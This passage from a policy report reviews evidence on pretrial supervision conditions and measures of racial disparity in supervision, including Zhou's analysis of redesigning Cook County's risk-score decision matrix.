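| No new felony charge | 80.5% | 79.4% | 1.0 (−4.3 to 6.3) |
| Reported to the court for missing a check-in | 34.4% | 41.5% | −7.1 (−13.4 to −0.9) |

In-person meetings had no clear effect on court appearance or new felony charges, but they led case managers to report more clients to the court. The meeting requirement caused the extra reports, since the clients who had to meet in person were otherwise similar to those who didn't. Case managers must report clients who miss a check-in and don't make contact within a few days or weeks, depending on the charge. A judge can then set bail or issue a warrant. One client told the researchers he was commuting back and forth for a ten-minute conversation,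 and others worried about their jobs.

The trial left out people facing gun charges and those who failed to show up for their first appointment within 30 days. Most court hearings were virtual at the time, and getting someone to log on may be easier than getting them to a courthouse, so the results might differ today.

The trial also suggests that judges are cautious. The city's assessment had recommended release without conditions for 76 percent of participants, yet nearly half were at the highest of the program's five supervision levels. A staff member described judges' tendency to raise the level as a "liability thing." People who would have come to court anyway can't benefit much from supervision, which may partly explain why the type of check-in made so little difference.

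### New York City's caseworkers

The Queens program is part of the city's supervised release program, which Skemer and colleagues evaluated as it operated from 2017 to 2019, before bail reform. They also used a risk-score cutoff, in this case the score above which defendants were ineligible.

The program sharply reduced money bail and pretrial detention, but it reduced unconditional release by a comparable amount. This suggests that, near the cutoff, roughly half of participants would otherwise have been released without conditions. This is some of the most direct evidence of net-widening because it doesn't depend on changes in countywide totals. The program affected few people at the time, since under 10 percent of defendants with eligible charges got the option and a defense lawyer had to agree before staff could screen anyone. That safeguard ended in 2020, when every defendant became eligible.

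Participants were no more likely than similar defendants to have a warrant for missing court, even though they spent less time in jail and their cases took longer, which gave them about twice as long to miss a court date. They also had no significant increase in arrests over nine months and were less likely to be convicted.

These are good results for a program that replaces bail. They don't show whether the caseworkers improved anyone's behavior, because the comparison group combined people who faced bail with people released without conditions. The program may have helped participants get to court, or most of them might have come anyway.

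The New York studies do not isolate the effect of services either. In Queens, about half of each group got a referral, most often for counseling, but the researchers had no data on who followed up on it. A proper test would need to assign some people to check-ins with services and others to check-ins alone.

Skemer and colleagues found no meaningful differences by race or ethnicity in the program's effects on bail, detention, warrants or new felony arrests. Estimates for subgroups are usually less precise than overall ones, so the study could have missed moderate differences. MDRC's later studies report only overall effects, though other researchers have estimated effects by race from Cook County's court data. If supervision works about equally well for every group, a court can't justify supervising Black defendants more often by claiming that they benefit more from it.

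### Text-message reminders

Courts can remind people of their hearing dates without supervising them. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) tested text message reminders with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients to receive automated reminders or none.

Judges issued warrants for missing court against 12.1 percent of clients who did not get the text messages and 9.7 percent of those who did. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on that 2.4-point drop is about 1.6 points, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 4 points. The share of clients jailed for missing court also fell, from 6.2 to 4.8 percent. On these figures, the office prevented one warrant for every 42 clients it texted and one jail stay for every 71.

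Earlier studies of automated reminders had mixed results, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. But a 2022 meta-analysis by Zottola and colleagues, which Anderson and colleagues cite, concluded that reminders reduce missed court dates.

Valentine and Picard were surprised to find no benefit from light supervision in the western metropolitan area, since it came with reminders and unsupervised release did not. The cutoff's limited effect on who received reminders can explain this. About a third of defendants there missed at least one court date. If reminders prevented a fifth of those failures, but crossing the cutoff raised the share of defendants receiving them by only 28 percentage points, the share missing a court date would fall by less than 2 points, which is well within the margin of error.

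Reminders can't get Luis time off work or stop someone who means to flee, and they can't be expected to prevent crime. None of these trials compared reminders directly with monitors, so monitors might get more people to court. But under the least-restrictive rule, a judge has little reason to order more than a text message if the only concern is that the defendant will forget the court date.

### Low-risk and high-risk defendants

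Research on supervision as a whole is somewhat more favorable than research on extra meetings. APPR's *Pretrial Monitoring Research Summary* (2025), a review from the initiative that helps courts use the PSA, associates supervision with somewhat higher court appearance rates. It finds no clear association with avoiding arrest, and no sign that more intensive supervision works better. It does find supervision more promising for people with the worst risk scores, which fits the risk principle behind many decision matrices.

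Federal evidence on low-risk defendants is consistent with this. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2009 study of federal courts by VanNostrand and Keebler, which linked electronic monitoring of these defendants to more missed court dates and more arrests. The link may not be causal, since judges may have seen dangers in the monitored defendants that their risk scores did not capture. The larger federal study by Bechtel and colleagues found no clear link between the number of conditions and revocation, but it has the same weakness and did not measure court appearance separately.

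The better-designed studies have barely tested supervision on the highest-risk defendants. Valentine and Picard's results apply to people near the cutoffs, and the Queens trial excluded many of the people whom staff considered most in need. Close supervision could therefore be worthwhile for a small group of the highest-risk defendants, even though it seems to do little for most people. That would support concentrating supervision on that group rather than expanding it.

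### The evidence by type of supervision

The comparison matters as much as the condition, so the table lists them together.

| Condition | Compared with | Effect | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic monitoring | Release | Fewer missed court dates and low-level cases, more bond violations | Differences between judges |
| Electronic monitoring | Jail | More low-level misconduct before trial, less costly crime later | Differences between judges |
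| Electronic monitoring | Similar defendants without monitors | No change in court appearance, more arrests for unclear reasons | Matched groups |
| Drug and alcohol testing | Similar defendants without testing | No overall change, but arrest results varied by place | Matched groups |
| Light supervision | No supervision | No detectable change, but a weak test | Risk-score cutoff |
| More frequent meetings | Fewer meetings | No detectable change, though a moderate benefit is possible | Risk-score cutoff |
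| Some in-person check-ins | Remote check-ins only | No clear change in warrants or felony charges, more reports to the court | Randomized trial |
| Check-ins with caseworkers | A mixture of bail and unconditional release | Less jail, with no significant rise in warrants or arrests | Risk-score cutoff |
| Text reminders | No text reminders | About a fifth fewer warrants for missing court | Randomized trial |

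## How can surveillance burden be measured as a gap in treatment?

Researchers have found little clear benefit from many of these conditions, which makes it more important to know who bears the burden. A county can start by calculating the gap between two groups' supervision rates, whether to test the advocates' claim about heavily policed communities or to track the burden from year to year. The calculation is easy, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which people the county counts.

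### The gap in supervision rates

Treatment disparity is the share of group A under supervision minus the share of group B under supervision. In statistics, "treatment" means any intervention, helpful or not. If a court supervises 30 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, the disparity is 10 percentage points. A disparity of zero means the rates are equal, and a negative disparity means the court supervises a larger share of group B.

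Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, writes the same thing as an equation:

Δ = E[T | group A] − E[T | group B]

The variable T is 1 for a person under supervision and 0 for anyone else, so its average in a group, written E[T], is the share of that group under supervision. In data on people released by Cook County's courts, Zhou reports a gap in this share of 0.0572, or almost 6 percentage points, between nonwhite and white defendants.

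The equation applies to benefits as well as burdens. Zhou also studies which San Francisco households complete the interview required to keep their food assistance. In that case, the group with the lower completion rate is worse off. With supervision, the group with the higher rate is usually worse off, unless most of its members would otherwise be in jail.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses "treatment disparity" in another sense, to mean that an algorithm formally treats groups differently, for example by using race as an input. It calls a difference in the share of each group that receives a given decision an "impact disparity." The PSA doesn't use race, so it has no treatment disparity in this sense, even in a county that supervises Black defendants far more often than white ones. The paper also proves that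 the most accurate way to shrink a gap in shares is to set a different cutoff for each group, so treatment disparity in this sense can be a remedy for the gap in supervision rates.

*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measures a gap in treatment causally, by comparing the treatment a person received with the treatment the same person would have received as a member of the other group. Its total measure includes any effect of race on the person's record, while its direct measure holds the record fixed. Both measures require a model of how race affects the other variables in the data, and an assumption that no hidden factor distorts the results. The simple difference in rates between groups requires only counts, but it can't show why the rates differ.

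### Comparison with other fairness measures

Most research on fair risk scores examines the quality of the predictions. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes three common standards of fairness. The first forbids the use of traits such as race. The second, classification parity, requires some measure of a tool's decisions, usually an error rate, to be equal across groups. The third, calibration, requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group.

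A tool can be well calibrated while the court that uses it supervises one group much more than another. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, with 300 high scorers in group A and 200 in group B. Without supervision, high scorers have a 40 percent chance of missing court and low scorers have a 10 percent chance. The court supervises all the high scorers and nobody else, and supervision lowers their chance of missing court to 30 percent.

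| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: share under supervision | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Calibration: high scorers' risk without supervision | 40% | 40% | None |
| Error rate: share supervised among those who would have come to court anyway | 22% | 14% | 8 points |
| Outcome: share who miss court | 16% | 14% | 2 points |

The court treats everyone with the same score alike, and a given score means the same thing for both groups. It still supervises group A one and a half times as often as the other group, because more of group A's members have high scores. A county would find nothing wrong if it checked only calibration, and a small difference if it checked only missed court dates.

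Researchers disagree about how to interpret the error-rate row. Corbett-Davies and Goel say such gaps are expected when risk differs between groups, even if a tool estimates each person's risk accurately. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) applies a stricter standard. It compares release rates for immigrant and native-born defendants who have the same potential for pretrial misconduct, and counts any difference as discrimination, whether it comes from prejudice, mistaken beliefs or accurate generalizations about the group.

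The gap in supervision rates is easier to measure than the error rate because researchers can calculate it from a list of who was under supervision. To calculate the error rate, they need to know which supervised people would have come to court anyway, and nobody can observe that directly.

The weakness of treatment disparity as a measure is that it ignores risk. If a court supervised the riskiest fifth of one group and a random fifth of the other, there would be no treatment disparity, although the court's decisions about the second group would be arbitrary. Whether equal rates are the right goal is a separate moral question.

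### Recommendations and take-up

Zhou argues that a fairness measure should focus on whether supervision is actually imposed (take-up), and not on recommendations alone, because a recommendation restricts nobody until a judge acts on it. A county can easily count how many people in each group its decision matrix recommends for supervision, but that count doesn't include what judges decide.

A group's supervised share depends on the share *r* recommended for supervision, the rate *p*₁ at which judges supervise people with that recommendation, and the rate *p*₀ at which they supervise people without it:

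supervised share = *r* × *p*₁ + (1 − *r*) × *p*₀

Suppose judges supervise 60 percent of the people recommended for supervision and 10 percent of everyone else. The matrix recommends supervision for 40 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

- Group A: 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 10% = 30%
- Group B: 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% = 20%

The gap in recommendations is 20 points, but the gap in supervision is 10. When judges respond to the advice the same way for both groups, the supervision gap equals the recommendation gap multiplied by *p*₁ − *p*₀, which is 0.5 here. If judges ignored the matrix, *p*₁ and *p*₀ would be equal and the recommendations would have no effect on the supervision gap.

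Now suppose that when supervision is recommended, judges follow the recommendation 70 percent of the time for group A but still 60 percent of the time for group B. Group A's supervised share rises to 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 10% = 34%, and the gap widens to 14 points. The matrix is the same as before, so an audit of recommendations would not show the change.

These causes have different remedies. A committee can redraw a matrix that recommends supervision too often for one group, but redrawing it won't change how judges respond to the same advice for different groups. Zhou estimates that judges in Cook County responded to recommendations differently across groups, even for defendants whom supervision would help equally. Zhou doesn't treat this as evidence of hostility, since the judges had no estimates of how much supervision would help.

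In New York City, judges followed similar recommendations at different rates for different racial groups. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) studied nearly 252,000 cases from 2021 to 2023. Among people charged with violent felonies, the city's risk tool recommended unconditional release for 78 percent of Black and Hispanic defendants and 77 percent of white defendants. Among those recommended for unconditional release, judges granted it to 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants.

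The gap between Black and white defendants fell from 17 points to 9 after the researchers controlled for other factors. They attribute much of the original gap to the weight judges gave to criminal history and unstable housing. The tool already includes both factors, so judges who also weigh them separately are in effect counting them twice.

The same study gives real values for the two response rates, if supervision, bail and detention all count as restrictions. In violent felony cases, judges imposed a restriction 96 percent of the time when the tool recommended against unconditional release, and 70 percent of the time when it recommended unconditional release. For misdemeanors, the rates were 75 and 17 percent. The recommendations matched judges' decisions much more closely in misdemeanor cases. But Goh and colleagues couldn't tell whether judges had looked at the recommendations, so they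 may not have influenced the decisions.

Studies elsewhere also find that judges don't follow risk tools uniformly. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that racial disparities in release grew after the state adopted its tool. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* reports that 15 percent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 percent of the time, while 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. Two defendants with the same recommendation can therefore have very different chances of release.

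A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a tool has much influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts' use of algorithms, describes the first randomized field trial of the PSA. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who didn't see them. Many of those judges might have made the same decisions without the tool.

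### Releases, arrests or residents

The size of the gap also depends on which group of people a county uses as the denominator when it calculates the share under supervision. Suppose police arrest 500 different people in each of two groups. Group A has 10,000 residents, and the court releases 400 of the people arrested and supervises 120 of those released. Group B has 30,000 residents, and the court releases 450 and supervises 90 of them.

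| Denominator | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People released | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| People arrested | 24% | 18% | 6 points | 1.3 |
| Residents | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.9 points | 4 |

Dividing the number of people supervised by the number released shows how often judges attach supervision when they release someone. This is the natural measure for checking decisions about release conditions, and Zhou uses it for Cook County, but it leaves out everyone in jail. Dividing by arrests instead shows how likely an arrest is to end in supervision. The gap is smaller by this measure because the court jails more of group A, and people in jail aren't under supervision.

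The rate per resident most closely matches the advocates' claim about communities. It measures how much supervision a group is under relative to its size, including the effect of unequal policing. The ratio is more informative than the difference here. A resident of group A is four times as likely to be under supervision as a resident of group B, but the difference is only 0.9 points because most residents are never arrested.

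Most of that difference arises before anyone reaches court. Police arrest 5 percent of group A's residents and 1.7 percent of group B's, a ratio of three. After arrest, people in group A are 1.3 times as likely to be supervised, and multiplying the two ratios gives the fourfold difference. If the court supervised 20 percent of released people in both groups, group A would still have 2.7 times as many people under supervision per resident. To equalize the rates per resident without changing group B's, the court would have to limit supervision to 7.5 percent of the people it released from group A.

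New York City has a similar pattern. Black people made up 52 percent of the cases that Goh and colleagues studied but 23 percent of the city's residents. By these figures, there were about 3.6 times as many cases per Black resident as per non-Black resident.

The choice between releases and arrests also matters in the New York data. The table covers violent felony cases in which the tool recommended unconditional release. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

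| Judge's decision | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional release | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| Bail or detention | 44% | 39% | 29% |
| Supervised release | 30% | 29% | 28% |
| Supervised share of those released without bail | 54% | 48% | 39% |

The supervision rate across all these cases differs by only 2 percentage points between Black and white defendants, but the gap is about 14 points among those released without bail. The second gap is larger because judges supervised similar shares of each group but set bail for or detained many more Black defendants and released many more white defendants without conditions.

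A gap in supervision among released people can close because judges jail more people from the more heavily supervised group. In the invented county, suppose judges jail 50 of the 120 people from group A whom they now supervise. The group's supervised share falls to 70 of 350, or 20 percent, and the gap disappears, although 50 more people are in jail. Counting jail and supervision together avoids this problem, because 44 percent of arrested people in group A are under one or the other both before and after the change. The Coalition to End Money Bond (2026) uses a combined count for the low scorers in the Chicago hearings its volunteers watched. Such a count treats supervision and jail as equivalent, so a county should also publish the two figures separately.

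Arrests are a questionable baseline if one group's offenses are more likely to lead to arrest. Zilka and colleagues' method for estimating offending can show how much this matters. If one in five offenses leads to arrest in group A and one in ten in group B, then 500 arrests in each group represent 2,500 offenses in group A and 5,000 in group B. The court then supervises 4.8 people per 100 offenses in group A and 1.8 in group B, a much wider relative gap than the one per arrest.

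Studies of policing face a similar problem. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) discusses earlier research that looked only at lethal force and found no bias against minorities. Later researchers argued that such comparisons should correct for what happens at earlier stages.

### What a yes-or-no count misses

Treatment disparity, like any simple count of people under supervision, does not distinguish home confinement from a monthly phone call. If everyone supervised in group A wore an ankle monitor and everyone supervised in group B only phoned in, the gap would still be 10 points. Majumdar and colleagues criticize fairness research for reducing bail and similar decisions to a yes or no, because the terms can also be discriminatory. They tested their alternative on loans, not bail.

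Measuring surveillance burden more accurately depends on better records. Cook County's data show which level of supervision the matrix recommended but not which level the judge imposed, so Zhou had to treat all supervision alike. A measure that does this also can't detect some reforms. Chicago Appleseed wants the county to reduce restrictions in steps for people who do well on a monitor. Someone who moved from a monitor to phone check-ins would have a much lighter burden but would still count as supervised.

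Violations should be counted separately because they can send a person to jail. But the number of violations depends partly on the rules for recording them. Until January 28, 2026, the Circuit Court of Cook County treated an absence as a major violation only if it lasted at least 48 hours. It then lowered the threshold to three hours, and the share of people listed as absent rose. Alarms from the devices did not increase, so the court attributes the rise to better detection. Comparing two groups in the same month avoids this problem, which would affect a comparison of one group before and after the change.

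The same rule can affect groups differently. A monitor's battery, for example, is more likely to die if the wearer has no reliable place to charge it. A higher violation rate in one group may therefore reflect poverty or unstable housing rather than defiance.

A count of current supervision also leaves out earlier surveillance. Two people on identical monitors count the same, even if one has never dealt with the police before and the other has spent years on probation in a heavily patrolled neighborhood. The advocates object partly because new monitoring adds to existing surveillance. A county could measure some of this accumulation by also counting people on probation and parole, or by recording how long each defendant had spent under supervision in the previous five years. Neither method would capture police stops or cameras.

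Comparing two broad groups can hide differences within them. Suppose a court releases equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It supervises 30 percent of the Black men and white women, and 10 percent of the Black women and white men. The supervised share is 20 percent for each race and each sex, so both gaps are zero, even though Black men and white women are three times as likely to be supervised as the other two groups. Zhou measures race and sex separately and combines all nonwhite defendants into one group. Majumdar and colleagues leave overlapping identities to future work.

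Smaller groups make the estimates less precise. With 400 and 450 people released, the 10-point gap in the invented county has a margin of error of about 6 points. If the comparison included only 50 women from each group, with the same supervision rates as in the full groups, the margin would be about 17 points, too wide to tell whether there was any gap. Small counties would have to combine several years of data.

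### Counting person-days

Person-days add duration to the measure by multiplying the number of people under supervision by the average number of days they spend on it. One person supervised for 90 days contributes 90 person-days, as do three people supervised for 30 days each. Suppose supervision in the invented county lasts an average of 90 days for group A and 60 days for group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
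|---|---|---|---|
| People supervised | 120 | 90 | 1.3 |
| Person-days | 10,800 | 5,400 | 2 |
| Person-days per person released | 27 | 12 | 2.25 |
| Person-days per resident | 1.08 | 0.18 | 6 |

The ratio per resident rises from four to six because group A has more people under supervision and their supervision lasts longer. If a county cut group A's average time under supervision to 60 days, the group's burden would fall by a third, but the treatment disparity would stay the same.

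Person-days also help with interpreting violations. Suppose staff report 54 violations in group A and 27 in group B, or 45 and 30 per 100 people supervised. Both groups have 5 violations per 1,000 person-days, so group A has more violations per person only because its members are supervised for longer. Without the person-day rate, the difference could be mistaken for harsher enforcement. Shortening supervision would probably do more to narrow the gap than retraining staff.

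Some counties already publish enough data to estimate surveillance burden. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Electronic Monitoring* page gives weekly counts of people on monitors before trial, broken down by demographic group. Multiplying each count by seven and adding the results over a year gives the approximate number of person-days on monitors. This method doesn't require tracking individuals, but it covers only electronic monitoring and misses people who start and finish between two counts.

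Counting person-days still gives a day of phone supervision the same weight as a day of home confinement. A county could weight each day by its severity, as *m* earlier compared a day on a monitor with a day in jail. But choosing weights is a value judgment, and different weights could change which group appears to bear the greater burden. A county can avoid that choice by publishing separate totals for check-ins, curfews and home detention. For monitors, it could also count hours of required confinement. A 12-hour nightly curfew is 84 hours a week, compared with 152 under the sheriff's default rules for home detention.

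Jail can distort this measure too. Someone whose release is revoked after ten days adds only ten person-days, so strict enforcement can make the burden of supervision look lighter. Researchers should therefore report days in jail alongside days under supervision. Open cases are also a problem because their final length is unknown. Excluding them would drop many of the longest periods of supervision, so researchers should count the days that fall within a fixed period, whether or not the case has ended.

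Person-days are also a poor test of a judge's fairness at the first hearing. Group A may have more supervision days because its cases involve more serious charges or go through slower courts, and the judge controls neither. The extra days are a burden on the people under supervision whatever the cause.

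## What happens when a release policy is designed to limit the gap?

A county can try to shrink its gap in supervision rates by changing which defendants its decision matrix recommends for supervision. Zhou estimated from Cook County court records that a redrawn matrix would cut the gap between nonwhite and white defendants by more than half. Almost all of that reduction comes from using data to choose the cutoffs, before adding any penalty for inequality. The records are coarse and Zhou calls the analysis exploratory, so the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

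### The Cook County records

The county's Office of the Chief Judge published the records in 2019, after using them to review an earlier bail reform, so they predate the end of money bail in Illinois. Zhou kept only the records of people the court released, with or without conditions.

| Item | Definition in the main analysis |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The matrix recommended supervision, at any level |
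| Treatment | The judge released the person under supervision, at any level |
| Outcome | The person failed to appear |
| Groups | Nonwhite and white, or female and male |
| Other information | Age, most serious charge, both PSA scores and the violence flag |

Zhou describes the program as electronic monitoring, but the estimates average over lighter and heavier conditions.

Judges often ordered supervision that the matrix had not recommended. The study depends on this disagreement because it compares defendants who had the same scores and charge but received different treatment. There would have been no such defendants if judges had always followed the matrix.

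### From a recommendation to a court appearance

A recommendation can change what the judge orders, and supervision can then change whether the defendant appears. Zhou estimates these two steps separately.

The first is the judges' responsiveness, which is how much a recommendation raises the chance that they order supervision. This is the difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ from the previous section, calculated for each kind of defendant. The second is the effect of supervision on the chance of missing court.

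Suppose the judges' responsiveness is 50 percentage points for one kind of defendant, as in the previous section's example. If supervision cuts these defendants' chance of missing court from 40 to 15 percent, the treatment effect is −25 points. Recommending supervision then changes their chance of missing court by 0.50 × (−25), or −12.5 points.

Multiplying the two numbers is valid only if a recommendation affects court appearance solely through supervision. That is plausible, since defendants presumably respond to the judge's order rather than the matrix's recommendation. But the model counts both ankle monitors and monthly check-ins as supervision, so it doesn't capture cases in which a recommendation leads a judge to order a monitor instead of check-ins.

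### When supervision is worth its cost

Zhou compares policies by giving each one a score that adds 100 points for every failure to appear and 20 for every person supervised. Lower scores are better. Zhou chose these weights arbitrarily, to illustrate the method.

The rule for recommending supervision follows from these charges. Let κ be the judges' responsiveness and τ the treatment effect. Failure to appear is a harm, so τ is negative when supervision helps. Recommending supervision for one person has two expected effects on the total cost:

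- The chance of supervision rises by κ, which adds 20κ.
- The chance of missing court changes by κτ, which adds 100κτ, a negative amount if supervision helps.

The overall change is κ(100τ + 20). If judges respond to recommendations at all, this change is negative only when τ is below −0.20, so supervision is worth its cost only if it cuts a person's chance of missing court by more than 20 percentage points.

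The defendants in the example meet that condition, because 0.50 × (−25 + 20) = −2.5. Zhou's general formulas are written for outcomes that a policy tries to increase, such as food-assistance payments. Anyone who applied them to missed court dates without reversing the sign of τ would recommend supervision for the people it harms.

With a 20-point penalty on supervision, the rule supervises someone only if doing so would cut their chance of missing court by at least 20 percentage points. Weekly calls would cut Dana's chance from 30 to 15 percent, a drop of only 15 points, so the rule would leave her unsupervised. Someone whose risk is below 20 percent can never qualify, however well supervision works. The threshold is high compared with the effect of text reminders in Santa Clara County, which cut warrants by 2.4 points. Supervision would have to achieve more than eight times as much to meet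 it.

Responsiveness to a recommendation doesn't affect whether a person meets the 20-point bar, but it matters when the county limits how many people it recommends. Suppose supervision would cut one defendant's risk by 40 points, but a recommendation raises the chance that the judge orders it by only 10 percentage points. The expected net benefit is 0.10 × (40 − 20), or 2. Supervision would cut a second defendant's risk by 30 points, and a recommendation raises the chance of supervision by 60 percentage points, so the expected net benefit is 0.60 × (30 − 20), or 6. A county with one recommendation left should use it on the second defendant, even though supervision would help the first more.

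This ranking can widen the gap between groups. If judges are more likely to follow a recommendation to supervise when the defendant is Black, recommendations for Black defendants will look more productive, and the policy will recommend supervision for them more often.

### How a penalty moves the bar

The cost score so far does not include inequality, so Zhou adds a penalty equal to λ times the treatment disparity, the difference between the two groups' supervision rates. A larger λ allows a greater increase in the original score in exchange for a smaller gap.

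Suppose a court releases 800 nonwhite and 200 white defendants, and supervises nonwhite defendants at a higher rate. Supervising one more nonwhite defendant raises that group's rate by 1/800 and widens the gap, while supervising one more white defendant raises the white rate by 1/200 and narrows it. On the scale where supervising a defendant costs 20, the penalty adds 1,000λ/800 to that cost for a nonwhite defendant and subtracts 1,000λ/200 for a white one. With λ at 2, the bars move as follows:

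| | Required cut in risk, no penalty | Required cut in risk, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonwhite defendants | More than 20 points | More than 22.5 points |
| White defendants | More than 20 points | More than 10 points |

The bar for white defendants moves four times as far because their group is a quarter the size of the other group. In general, the bar for the more supervised group rises by λ divided by that group's share of the released population, and the bar for the other group falls by λ divided by its own share.

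A penalty like this can narrow the gap by adding people to supervision. In the example, a white defendant whose risk would fall by 12 points is newly recommended for supervision only to even out the rates. Hardly any advocates who object to the gap would welcome that, so it matters which group's rate changes.

In Zhou's results for race, a larger penalty substantially lowers the share of nonwhite defendants under supervision, raises the white share only a little, and makes the cost score slightly worse. This would happen if many nonwhite defendants were just above the 20-point threshold and few white defendants were just below it. There is much less room to narrow the gap between women and men.

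These results show what is possible but are not a proposal a court could adopt. They start from the policy with the lowest cost score rather than from what Cook County's judges were doing. The recommendation can also depend on race, so two defendants with the same expected benefit could get different advice. A court that openly used a separate cutoff for each race would invite a legal challenge.

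### Redrawing the matrix

Zhou's second analysis is closer to something a county committee could use. It keeps the familiar grid of PSA scores and searches for the boxes that should carry a recommendation, without using race as an input.

"Recommendation" now refers only to the highest levels of supervision, rather than to any level. The county's matrix recommended those levels for about 18 percent of people, and Zhou did not allow a new matrix to exceed that share. If a new matrix recommends the highest levels for one pair of scores, it must also recommend them for every higher pair.

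The published data group the scores into 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6, which leaves nine boxes. If each box either carries a recommendation or doesn't, only 20 grids satisfy the consistency rule, and the ceiling excludes some of those. (Zhou's method also allows a box to recommend supervision for only some of the people in it.)

Predicting what judges would do under a new grid is harder. The county's matrix gave the same advice for everyone in the same situation, so the data can't show how judges would have treated those defendants if the matrix had given the opposite advice. An earlier method by Ben-Michael and colleagues handles this by allowing for a range of possible outcomes for defendants. Zhou needs a range only for the judges' responses, because judges departed from the matrix often enough that supervised and unsupervised defendants can be compared.

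The range depends on a limit on how sharply judges' behavior can change between similar defendants. Zhou set this limit at 17 percentage points for each unit of difference, the largest change found where the data allowed the comparison. Suppose judges supervise 50 percent of the people in a box that has always carried a recommendation. If a box one unit away started to carry one, judges would supervise between 33 and 67 percent of the people in it. Zhou also assumes that recommending strict supervision never makes a judge less likely to order supervision.

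The worst-case gap is the largest one that these ranges allow. The table compares it with the actual gap under the county's matrix.

| Matrix | Gap between nonwhite and white supervision rates |
|---|---|
| Cook County's own | 0.0572 (actual) |
| Lowest cost score | 0.0246 (worst case) |
| Lowest cost score, with separate grids by age | 0.0229 (worst case) |
| Separate grids by age, with a disparity penalty | 0.0217 (worst case) |

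If the court released 1,000 people from each group, the old matrix would leave 57 more nonwhite than white people under supervision. With the lowest-cost matrix, the difference would be at most 25. This comparison favors the old matrix because it compares that matrix's actual figure with the new matrix's worst case.

The first redesign, which has no fairness penalty, accounts for more than nine tenths of the total reduction in the gap. As far as Zhou knows, nobody had used data to choose the county's original cutoffs. The county therefore hadn't deliberately given up equality for better results, and it could narrow the gap considerably before having to choose between the two.

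Zhou attributes the improvement to recommending strict supervision only for people at the highest risk of missing court. Such a matrix would probably not recommend it for Dana, who scored 4 for missing court. A committee might object that the cost score leaves out crime prevention, which was one purpose of the old matrix. The objection would be stronger if there were better evidence that supervision prevents arrests.

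The new matrix may also recommend strict supervision for fewer people, because 18 percent is a ceiling. Cutting recommendations tends to narrow the gap even if the remaining ones are distributed just as unequally. If a matrix recommends supervision for 20 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, halving both shares cuts the difference from 10 percentage points to 5. For the advocates this is a real gain, but it comes from supervising fewer people rather than from selecting them more fairly.

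Adding the penalty to the single grid did not narrow the gap further, which Zhou attributes to the grid being too simple. Giving younger and older defendants separate grids left a little more room to narrow it. Zhou tried each possible age cutoff, and the resulting grids tended to drop supervision recommendations for older people with low new-arrest scores. However, no grid can remove the whole gap, because judges also supervise people without a recommendation. Any inequality in those decisions would remain even if the county stopped using its grid.

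### What the records leave out

Zhou estimates the effect of supervision by comparing defendants who look alike in the records. The comparison is fair only if the records contain everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's chance of appearing in court, which Zhou considers unlikely. If judges had unrecorded reasons to expect trouble from the people they assigned to supervision, supervision would look less effective than it is. Rivera largely avoided this problem in the same county by using the near-random assignment of judges.

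Zhou tested how much hidden reasons matter by repeating the redesign while letting those reasons change the odds of supervision by a factor of up to 1.247. For example, if the recorded facts suggest a 50 percent chance of supervision, the true chance could be anywhere from about 45 to 55 percent. Zhou got this factor by removing the new-arrest score, one of the strongest predictors of judges' choices, from the recorded data. In 95 percent of cases, the odds changed by no more than this factor.

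The matrix Zhou chose under this allowance had a worst-case gap of 0.0263, still less than half the actual one. The calculation also used a looser limit on judges' responses, 20.4 points instead of 17. But the method's conclusions about who benefits from supervision became more cautious.

The test covers hidden reasons about as influential as the new-arrest score, but some could be stronger. Certain rare charges changed the odds of supervision much more than the score did, and Zhou left charges out of the benchmark because they didn't suit the method. A threat described to a judge in court but missing from the data might have a similarly large influence.

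Hidden reasons are a bigger problem for Zhou's conclusion that the new matrices would add few missed court dates than for the estimated gap. The number of missed court dates depends on whether supervision works, but the gap doesn't once a matrix has been chosen. The gap then depends on how many people from each group fall in each box and how judges respond to the recommendations.

Other limits affect both results. The court grouped ages and scores to protect privacy, so a defendant who scored 3 can't be told apart from one who scored 4. A county would need finer data to fill in a full grid of 36 boxes. The records also don't distinguish levels of supervision, so the estimates would not show whether a new matrix that narrowed the gap still left most of the ankle monitors on nonwhite defendants.

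Leaving out detained defendants makes sense if, as Zhou assumes, a new matrix wouldn't change whom judges jail. But a judge who sees no recommendation for strict supervision might release the defendant without conditions, or might decide that release is too risky. If judges chose jail, the gap could appear to shrink, as it did in the previous section's invented county. The law has also changed since the real county collected its data, so its judges now release a different group of people.

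The predictions also assume that judges will keep responding to recommendations as they did before. Zhou cites research suggesting that judges are slow to change their habits, but a judge who learned that the county had tightened its criteria might take each remaining recommendation more seriously. This possibility is a reason to make small changes and measure how judges respond before making larger ones.

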